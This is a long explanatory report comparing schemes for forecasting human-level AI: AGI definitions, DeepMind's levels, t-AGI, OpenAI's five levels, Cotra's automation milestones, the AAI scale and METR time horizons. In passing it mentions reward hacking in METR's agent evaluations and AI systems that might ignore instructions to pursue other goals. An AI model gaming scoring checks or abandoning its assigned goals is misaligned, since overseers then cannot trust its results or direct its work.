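# Staged Milestones for Forecasting Human-Level AI: Autonomous Agency, Physical-World Control and Scientific Leadership

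## What counts as matching human achievement across disciplines?

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do a wide range of human work about as well as people do. Forecasters have tried for decades to predict when it will arrive. Many now split the question into milestones, which are intermediate levels of capability that they can forecast and check one at a time. Three such milestones are AI that works on its own, AI that acts in the physical world and AI that leads scientific research.

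Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Definitions of the threshold differ. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, quotes a 1997 definition under which AGI would rival or surpass the human brain and serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 1997 definition includes physical work in factories and on battlefields, while the amount of physical work OpenAI's definition covers depends on how "most" is interpreted.

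### Four things the phrase leaves open

The term "human level" is ambiguous about which humans are meant. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that the AI companies' definitions could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everyone. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), proposed a graded scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th. Limiting the comparison to skilled adults raises the standard considerably. Most people cannot translate Hungarian at all, for example, so the median translator is far harder to match than the median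 person. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), chose a well-educated adult as their standard instead.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and denies that "human-level" has a well-defined reference point, because nobody has fixed the list of tasks, how to add up abilities, or the resources each side may use. That seems right about the phrase on its own. The objection is weaker against a definition that specifies those things, even arbitrarily, and a forecaster can use an arbitrary threshold as long as someone can check whether it has been met.

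Definitions of AGI also differ on whether physical tasks count. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this definition is not general because it excludes physical tasks such as locomotion. DeepMind's researchers exclude them deliberately because, according to VentureBeat's *Here is how far we are to achieving AGI according to DeepMind*, they hold that AGI does not need a body. By contrast, *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "physical AGI" for a system that acts reliably in the physical world and solves unfamiliar problems there, across many domains, about as well as capable humans.

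Autonomy and cost get less attention, though they can move a forecast date by years. A 2023 blog post, Second Thoughts' *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?*, treats them as separate scales. Its author cites self-driving cars as evidence that going from 99% of a job to all of it can take many years. The post calls a human-level system a laboratory curiosity at $1,000 an hour and profoundly transformative at $1 an hour. The author assumes that running costs fall about tenfold every two years, so two people who agree about the technology could still give dates six years apart if only one of them had the lower price in mind.

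### What the main terms require

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The paper defines full automation of labor as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation, rather than any task, better and more cheaply than people. Both survey questions excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

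The two definitions describe almost the same event, yet the survey's even-odds dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They guess, among other things, that people picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or that they imagine adoption despite the instruction. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. It also uses a much lower bar for HLMI, taken from an older survey, of doing most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Anyone comparing HLMI dates therefore has to check which definition the respondents saw.

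A more recent definition of AGI adds numerical thresholds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The poll defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A system that cost three times as much as a person could therefore qualify as AGI under this definition but fail to qualify as HLMI solely because of its cost.

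Transformative AI is a different kind of term because it is defined by its effect, so a system with any mixture of skill, autonomy and price can qualify. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

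| Term | Which humans | Which tasks | Autonomy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI) | "Humans", with no level given | Most economically valuable work | High | Open |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90th-percentile professionals, at their 2025 performance | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Open | At most five times human labor |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers | Every task, physical ones included | Unaided | Below human workers |
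| Full automation of labor (Grace and colleagues) | Human workers | Every occupation, physical ones included | Unaided | Below human workers |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky, in Sarma and colleagues) | Open | Whatever produces the effect | Open | Open |

### One broad system, or many narrow ones

All the versions of AGI above require a single system to have the full range of abilities. Search engines have recalled more facts than any person for at least a decade, and Excel solves complex financial equations instantly, but as Fletcher and Khan remark, nobody describes a search engine as AGI. DeepMind's scale places AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, at the virtuoso level but classifies it as narrow AI. A collection of such programs would still not cover jobs that require combining two of their abilities, or an ability nobody has built a program for.

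*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) separates definitions of AGI that require a system to perform any intellectual task a human can from those that require it to be able to *learn* any such task from a reasonable amount of experience. A large enough collection of narrow programs behind one interface might meet the first kind of definition, but it would fail the second because it could not learn an unfamiliar task.

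A harder case is a system that proves theorems as well as the best mathematicians but cannot run a wet laboratory, where people handle cells and chemicals. AI abilities are already uneven in a similar way. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, made ten predictions about AI in January 2026 and scored them that August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She found that AI had advanced much further in mathematics than she expected, with agents settling more than a dozen open questions, but that it still clearly could not organize a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish.

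Whether the theorem prover counts as human-level depends on the definition. It is not HLMI, because "every task" includes pipetting, and it does not fully automate labor, because laboratory technician is an occupation. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, its inability to do bench work does not count against it, but it would also have to outperform strong accountants, lawyers and editors at their desk work, and proving theorems does not bring it close to that. OpenAI's definition gives no clear answer until someone specifies how much valuable work is physical. The prover could still be transformative AI, even if it met none of the other definitions, if its mathematics changed the economy enough.

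The reason an AI system fails in the laboratory also matters a good deal. If it only lacks hands, it can still choose the experiment, write the protocol and interpret the results while technicians do the pipetting, which is how many senior biologists work. But if it doesn't know what to do when a cell culture dies for no visible reason, the failure is one of judgment and should count even under a purely cognitive definition.

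### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even with a complete definition, "when will it arrive?" could refer to any of three events that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. The capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes later, when products and workflows put the capability to wide use. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

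Nobody knows how long the gaps will be. Sarma and colleagues contrast electrification, which took two to four decades to raise productivity across US manufacturing, with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the first figure measures the time from adoption to economic effect, while the second measures only adoption. AI could therefore spread quickly and still transform the economy slowly. The models may also have lacked some of the capability needed. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* uses this to explain why models could match industry experts on a benchmark of realistic job tasks while economic effects stayed muted.

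### Medians, resolution criteria and the case for stages

Forecasters usually summarize their view of such an event as a median forecast, the date by which they think it is as likely as not to have happened. The range around a median can be very wide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's poll, the median expert put AGI at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. For a person with exactly those views, the unconditional chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), sometime between 2050 and 2065.

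Resolution criteria are the written rules for what evidence will count as the event having happened. The Institute's rule requires more than half of its panelists to vote that AGI exists. Public forecasting platforms need concrete conditions that someone can verify. Sarma and colleagues observe that this requirement narrows the target and probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with a broader definition.

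Such details matter more as the date gets closer. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. A three-year difference between definitions barely changes a forecast of forty years but doubles a forecast of three. In her 2026 guesses about AI research, for example, she gave it a couple of years until AI could just barely keep the research going without people, another couple until losing the AI would hurt the research more than losing the people, and up to one more until the people only got in the way. Her forecast therefore ranges from about two years to five, depending on which milestone is used.

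Staged milestones make the choice of definition visible and can be checked sooner. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* recommends them for tracking progress and calibrating forecasts. Cotra's exercise illustrates this use. By August she knew she had been too cautious about mathematics, whereas forecasters cannot yet learn anything from a prediction for 2050. However, Cotra concedes that she picked her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI, so a run of early successes may exaggerate progress on everything else.

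A concrete stage can also reveal a disagreement that the word "AGI" hides. In January 2026, Cotra proposed in Planned Obsolescence that people forecast a "self-sufficient" AI population, one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died, including by maintaining the power stations and chip factories it needs. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, thinks it might never happen. Cotra suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find her view crazy.

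Different decisions also depend on different stages. The Second Thoughts post argues that a few expert-level systems in one laboratory might be enough to design a bioweapon, while upending the whole economy would take many millions of them, probably with bodies. Sarma and colleagues describe wargames from 2024 in which players' policy advice varied dramatically with their definition of AGI.

A theorem prover could lead research in mathematics without controlling anything physical, so each of the three stages needs its own definition. AI has autonomous agency when it pursues a goal over many steps, and recovers from its errors, without a human directing each step. It has physical-world control when it perceives, decides and acts through robots or other machines without a human operator. It has scientific leadership when it chooses research questions and carries them through to important results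 that other scientists accept.

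## Which sets of stages have been proposed, and how do they differ?

No published scheme uses exactly the three stages of autonomous agency, physical-world control and scientific leadership. The best-known schemes measure different things: how a system's skill compares with people's, how long a task it can finish, what kind of job it does, or how much output would fall without human workers. Few require any physical ability. "Level 3" in one scheme therefore has no fixed counterpart in another, and a forecast date for reaching it means little unless the scheme is named.

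### Skill compared with people's

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI is a grid of performance against generality. Morris and colleagues define six performance levels. Level 0 has no AI. An Emerging system, at Level 1, does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Levels 2 to 4, called Competent, Expert and Exceptional (the team's newer name for "virtuoso"), are set by percentiles of skilled adults. A Superhuman system, at Level 5, outperforms everyone. Generality has two categories. Narrow systems do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general ones do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

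The team rates a general system at the level it reaches on most tasks, regardless of how well it does on the rest. In September 2023 they judged ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other things, such as mathematics and factual accuracy, so they called it an "Emerging AGI" overall. They also placed older definitions of AGI on the grid, which shows how far apart those definitions are. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, popularized the idea of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which corresponds to Competent. OpenAI's definition, which emphasizes replacing labor, corresponds to Exceptional, two levels higher.

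The grid is imprecise. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or set a number for "most tasks". They expect the pass mark on an eventual test to be a very high percentage, though probably not 100%, and leave both the test and the figure to later work. They are also inconsistent about the comparison group. The percentiles should refer to adults who have the skill in question, yet the paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, and most people lack that skill. The Emerging level is also very wide, running from an unskilled person to just below the median skilled adult, so AI could progress for years without changing level.

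*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits the grid with treating generality explicitly but criticizes the lack of an agreed procedure for revising its levels or choice of benchmarks, both of which remain tied to DeepMind. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid classifies systems only as narrow or general. They propose five levels of generality instead, which, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are.

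Morris and colleagues give autonomy its own scale because a more capable system can be given more autonomy but doesn't have to be. At level 0 a human does everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool for routine subtasks, and at level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work, but only when someone calls on it. It is an equal collaborator at level 3, an expert that leads while a person gives feedback at level 4, and a fully autonomous agent at level 5. The paper pairs level 5 with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. This now looks too cautious for software, where far weaker agents already run alone for long stretches. But the team also expects a level 5 agent to know when to consult people, and a long unattended run doesn't demonstrate that.

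DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which uses a profile of abilities instead of levels. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. The paper proposes testing an AI system on private tasks for each faculty and giving the same tasks, with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The profile shows what share of the sample the system beats on each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real work. The paper doesn't specify which profile would count as AGI, and it reports large gaps in the tests then available for metacognition,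 attention, learning and social cognition.

The profile also changed the comparison group. The grid compares a programming system with people who can program, whereas the profile compares it with educated adults in general, most of whom cannot. A system could therefore be only Competent at coding on the grid but outperform 99% of the new sample on a coding task. The new taxonomy also lists motor control, which is optional in the grid, as one of the abilities under generation. However, the paper does not specify how much lacking a body would lower a system's generation score.

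Legg uses a simpler three-step scale in interviews. As reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and superintelligence goes beyond that. A system could therefore count as minimal AGI without scientific leadership, which belongs to full AGI on this scale.

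### Skill over longer tasks

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed grading AI by time. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do them. The AI can take as long as it likes. These are some of the tasks Ngo gives for each value of t:

| Time the experts have | Examples of what the AI must do better |
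|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognize objects, judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up facts |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, diagnose patients, give legal opinions |
| 1 day | Develop an app, review scientific papers, negotiate a deal |
| 1 month | Found a startup, write an operating system, make new scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

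The scale stops at a year because Ngo thinks longer projects almost always split into parts that people can do without the full context. Ngo adds a second number, n, for abilities beyond any individual's, which is the number of people working together. Ngo describes superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would beat all of humanity collaborating for a year. In 2023, Ngo rated existing systems as 1-second AGIs that were close to being 1-minute AGIs.

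The main objection to the scale is that time, though convenient, is a poor measure of difficulty. A commenter on the post noted that summarizing a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of lidar (a laser range sensor) might each take an expert a month, but only the design work requires a month of building up concepts that exist nowhere on the internet. Ngo replied that a really good month-long summary would need some of the same exploration. Ngo also claimed only that tasks of equal length will fall closer together than people would otherwise expect. Another commenter objected to the top of the scale, because becoming a surgeon takes far longer than a year. An AI that could do every existing profession but could not learn a new one would still leave people with work to do.

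Later events give the first commenter considerable support. The agents that had settled open questions in mathematics by August 2026 still could not organize a wedding, even though that takes an expert no longer than settling an open question.

METR's time horizon measure resembles t-AGI but is much narrower. It covers only software tasks, and the AI has to succeed only at a stated rate. In March, when Cotra (2026) revisited her forecasts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the estimated time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had so few very long tasks. Models have improved since. That evidence was not enough to call Opus 4.6 a 12-hour AGI, because the test did not cover work such as diagnosing patients or negotiating deals, and a 50% chance of finishing a task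 is not the same as beating most experts at it.

### Kinds of job

OpenAI's five levels are the easiest to remember. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown them to its staff:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents, which can spend days acting on a user's behalf.
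4. Innovators, which can help to come up with inventions.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an entire organization.

OpenAI told staff at the time that its systems were at the first level and close to the second.

The obvious objection is that the five levels describe different applications of AI rather than increasing amounts of one thing. Reasoning is a skill, acting for days is a degree of autonomy, and doing an organization's work is an economic role. A system can also skip levels. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has helped scientists make discoveries, which is roughly what Level 4 describes, but it can't hold a conversation. Knowing that a system is an innovator therefore doesn't tell you whether it would be useful as an agent.

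The levels also don't specify how well a system must perform to reach them. An assistant that books the right restaurant one time in three and one that reliably runs a week-long software project could both count as agents, because both act on a user's behalf. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, criticizes ladders of "reasoners", "agents" and "organizations" in general for describing stages without measuring how autonomous a system is.

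The order of OpenAI's levels makes sense as a product plan, since each level hands over more responsibility than the one before, and it was informative about what the company meant to build next. A forecaster who wants to use the levels has to supply the missing thresholds. Thresholds are also missing from the sequence that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later attached to the years 2025 to 2027, which ends with robots.

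### What happens when the people leave

Ajeya Cotra's scheme does not compare AI with any individual. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, takes a whole sector of the economy and imagines removing either the people or the machines. Suppose people and AI together produce 100 units of output. Call what the AI would produce alone *a*, and what the people would produce alone *p*. The three thresholds are then:

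- **Adequacy:** *a* is greater than 0. The AI can just about limp along without anyone.
- **Parity:** *a* is greater than *p*. Losing the AI would cost more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** *a* is greater than 100. Output would rise if the people left.

Farming is an example of why *a* and *p* need to be considered separately. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, which puts *p* below 10. But *a* is still 0, because the machinery can't run without people to operate it. Parity is also a weaker condition than the word suggests. Farming would pass it if robots alone could bring in 12% of today's harvest, even though most people would starve on a harvest that small. Supremacy is much more demanding. Cotra's example is chess, where a human partner now only uses up resources.

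She had earlier used a different threshold for AI research, "full automation", which meant that firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress by less than 25%. She describes this as somewhat better than parity, but strictly, neither condition implies the other. For example, if AI alone could maintain 80% of the pace and people alone could maintain 90%, research would be fully automated in her earlier sense but would not have reached parity.

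The 25% figure also depends on whether one counts research labor or the speed of discovery. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes for simplicity that making discoveries twice as fast takes four times the research labor. On that assumption, a company that lost 44% of its research labor would make discoveries only 25% more slowly (0.75 squared is about 0.56). Parity avoids this problem because the side that does more useful research is ahead by either measure.

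Adequacy is hard to observe. No company would hand its research over to AI as soon as AI could barely manage it, so the milestone could pass without anyone noticing. In April 2026 Cotra thought that giant teams of agents left alone would probably get stuck within weeks, but she would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. Evidence of speedup doesn't settle the question, because adequacy depends entirely on what AI would do without people. In November she discussed a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year before. From this she estimated that AI was multiplying the effective labor of the company's researchers by perhaps ten, which is an estimate of how much slower they would be without AI.

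Cotra applies the three thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers the chips, factories, factory equipment, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. Her guesses of roughly two to five years were for the research milestones. In the version of the post that Planned Obsolescence shared with the Effective Altruism Forum, she describes a route to the production milestones. The AI that emerges from research supremacy would learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make semiconductors. Reaching the production milestones would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

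"Mainly" is an important qualifier here, since factories and mines take years to build even when everybody knows how. But the scheme does at least make forecasters account for the physical world. Cotra argues that AI with production supremacy would beat humans at practically any physical goal whose success an outsider could check, and she places this stage well beyond self-sufficient AI.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, starts with a similar test but later switches to a test of skill. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), which reaches parity for one kind of work because a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would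 rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a higher bar than parity at the same company, which would compare the AI with the researchers who already work there.

The definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) involves no hypothetical firings. Such an AI matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. That would be enough to automate all white-collar work. The project then defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition assumes a common unit for measuring both leads, such as chess ratings, but few kinds of work have one, and history is among those that don't.

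The group has also changed which milestone it emphasizes. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) used full coding automation for its headline comparison with the older *AI 2027* forecasts, while the November 2026 update is mostly about the SAR. The headline dates in the two publications therefore refer to different events.

### Measured axes and gates

Chojecki tries to define stages by measurable criteria instead of prose descriptions. The Autonomous AI (AAI) scale runs from AAI-0 (software that follows a fixed script) to AAI-4 (full AGI) and AAI-5 (superintelligence). A system's level depends on "gates", which combine minimum scores on ten axes with tests of whether the system can improve and maintain itself. The axes are autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination with others, embodiment, accuracy of its model of the world, and economic throughput.

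Each axis has a formula. For autonomy, the evaluator counts the actions a system takes on each task without interruption, divides by a cap, limits the result to 1 and averages over the tasks. With a cap of 100 actions, a system that took 40 on one task and 250 on another would average 0.7. For generality, the evaluator sorts tasks into families and calculates the share of families in which the system's average quality reaches a threshold. The evaluator then calibrates the raw scores so that a strong existing baseline, such as a well-tuned language model working alone, scores 0 and a reference target, such as a team of experts, scores 1.

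The formula for autonomy doesn't include whether the task succeeded, so a system that takes 100 pointless actions gets the maximum score. But Chojecki also asks evaluators to report the share of tasks completed without human help, which seems closer to what most people mean by autonomy.

The test for self-revision is more careful because it compares the revised system with a frozen copy of the old version. Suppose a system alters its own workflow and its score rises from 60 to 70, while the frozen copy rises from 60 to 64 on the same tests. The revision gets credit for only 6 points, because the other 4 would have come anyway. Chojecki also scores how much of the proposing, implementing and checking the system did itself. A separate coefficient, κ (kappa), measures how much capability the system gains per unit of resources it decides to spend.

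The ten axes combine into one index through a weighted geometric mean, which gives uneven systems a lower score than an ordinary average would. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9 on nine axes and 0.1 on the tenth gets 0.72 instead of 0.82. If the tenth score is 0, the index is also 0. Because the calibration assigns 0 to anything at or below the baseline, a system that only matches the baseline at coordinating with others would score 0 overall.

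*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) restates the scheme in a more general form and replaces the single number with a separate score for each family of abilities. Each score is the worst result across that family's test sets. AAI-4 requires sustained self-improvement without human help, with κ above zero across diverse tests. This is an unusual condition for AGI, because an AI that did every professional's job superbly but never improved itself would fail it.

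The scale's numbers make it easier to dispute than labels such as "agents" and "innovators", which is an advantage. But someone still has to make arbitrary choices about the tasks, weights, baselines and cap on actions, and Chojecki recommends a different cap for each domain. The paper's placement of present-day systems is based on synthetic experiments. The paper also contains a proof that an AAI-3 system will eventually become a superintelligence, but the proof assumes that the system improves fast enough, and forecasters disagree about whether any real system would.

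### One coding agent on every scheme

A hypothetical coding agent has no body and works unattended. It usually finishes software projects that would take a good engineer a week, and does them better than nine in ten professional programmers. At other desk work, it is about as good as a beginner. People still choose its projects. A leading AI company would rather give up its software engineers than give up this agent.

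| Scheme | What it measures | Physical ability | Verdict on the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Skill and generality | Optional | Expert at coding, Emerging AGI overall |
| DeepMind's autonomy scale | How people and AI divide the work | Open | Level 5 in use, if it knows when to ask for help |
| DeepMind's cognitive profile | Skill in ten faculties | One ability among many | An uneven profile, with no level |
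| t-AGI | Skill at tasks of a given length | Not required | A week for software, perhaps a minute overall |
| OpenAI's five levels | A mixture of skill, autonomy and economic role | Not mentioned | Level 3, an agent |
| Cotra's stages for AI research | Dependence on humans | Slight | Adequacy uncertain |
| Cotra's stages for AI production | Dependence on humans | Essential | No stage reached |
| AI Futures sequence | Dependence on humans, then skill | Not required | First stage reached |
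| AAI scale | Ten axes, including autonomy and throughput | One axis of ten | Zero on the index if embodiment has any weight |

This agent has completed the AI Futures Project's first stage on the way to superintelligence. In Cotra's production sector, it is at the same stage as a tractor in farming. Both assessments are correct, but an agent's stage on one scale is a poor guide to its stage on the other.

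Changing the agent or how it is used affects its place in each scheme differently. If its owners connect it to a capable robot, its index on the AAI scale can rise from zero and AI production comes a little closer, but its place in the AI Futures sequence stays the same. Competence in law and accounting would raise its standing as a t-AGI and might eventually make it a Competent AGI, but would bring it no closer to being an Automated Coder. If a manager has to approve every step, the agent drops to collaborator on DeepMind's autonomy scale and loses most of its autonomy score on the AAI scale, even though its skill hasn't changed.

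None of the schemes tracks autonomous agency, physical-world control and scientific leadership separately. OpenAI's levels include agents and something like scientists but leave out the physical world. The AAI scale has axes for autonomy and embodiment but none for science. Cotra's thresholds come closest, because they all require AI to work without people and her two sectors stand in for science and physical work. However, the sector standing in for science is AI research, which is only one science and an unusual one, since most of its experiments run on computers.

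A dispute in September 2026 suggests that a shared set of stages would help settle whether AGI has arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said the age of AGI had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed. But according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, Legg called the announcement premature and kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

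OpenAI's definition is stricter than the one Legg popularized, sitting two levels higher on DeepMind's own grid. Legg also judged that Astra fell short of OpenAI's definition. Unless Brockman was using a looser definition than the one in OpenAI's charter, he and Legg disagree about what Astra can do, and agreeing on a scale would not have resolved that.

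## When does an AI system count as an autonomous agent?

Brockman and Legg disagree partly about how much AI can do on its own. There is now a good deal of data on this question, mostly from software. The data are easy to misread because "autonomous" can mean that a system works for a long time without help, chooses its own methods, or chooses its own goals.

A system can have some of these abilities and lack others. A thermostat works for years without help but chooses nothing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a goal and letting it choose the method, shortly before the model's release in November 2026. He asked for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, and the model made a video with a twist ending without any feedback along the way.

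An autonomous agent must work out how to reach a goal, but it doesn't have to choose the goal. Sarma and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AGI, which they define by measurable task performance rather than autonomous goal pursuit. This is sensible for forecasting, because even quite a weak system could ignore its instructions and pursue something else, though that would be a serious safety problem. The distinction is less clear on long projects. An engineer told to "improve the billing system" must decide what to fix first, what to leave alone and when to stop, and each of these decisions is a small choice of goal. Current agents are worse at such choices than at writing the code.

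### How to read a time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, which describes how difficult tasks are by how long a skilled person needs for them. The name is misleading. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a ten-hour horizon does not mean an agent can run alone for ten hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

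METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the result. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

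The agent then tries each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring program without really doing the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's predicted chance of success at each task length. The curve uses the logarithm of length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same increase as going from ten to twenty. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

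Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and its curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. Its predicted chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6*d*))

where *d* is the number of times 10 hours must halve to reach the length of the task. (For tasks longer than 10 hours, *d* is negative.) An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so 0.6*d* has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. That makes *d* about 2.3, and halving 10 hours 2.3 times gives about 2 hours.

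| Task length for a skilled person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 40 hours | 23% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 47 minutes | 90% |
| 3 minutes | 99% |

Someone who needs this agent to succeed four times in five can therefore give it tasks only a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. The slope matters as much as the horizon. With a slope of 1.2 instead of 0.6, the agent would have the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of about four and a half hours.

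The example is close to real measurements. LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a slope just under 0.6. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore have helped with only some of its failures. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the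 time, but GPT-5 would not solve much more than two-thirds of these tasks with any number of attempts.

### From fifty minutes to a working week

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which put the 50% horizon of the best models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 50 minutes. That horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. Later models have roughly kept to the faster pace.

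| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

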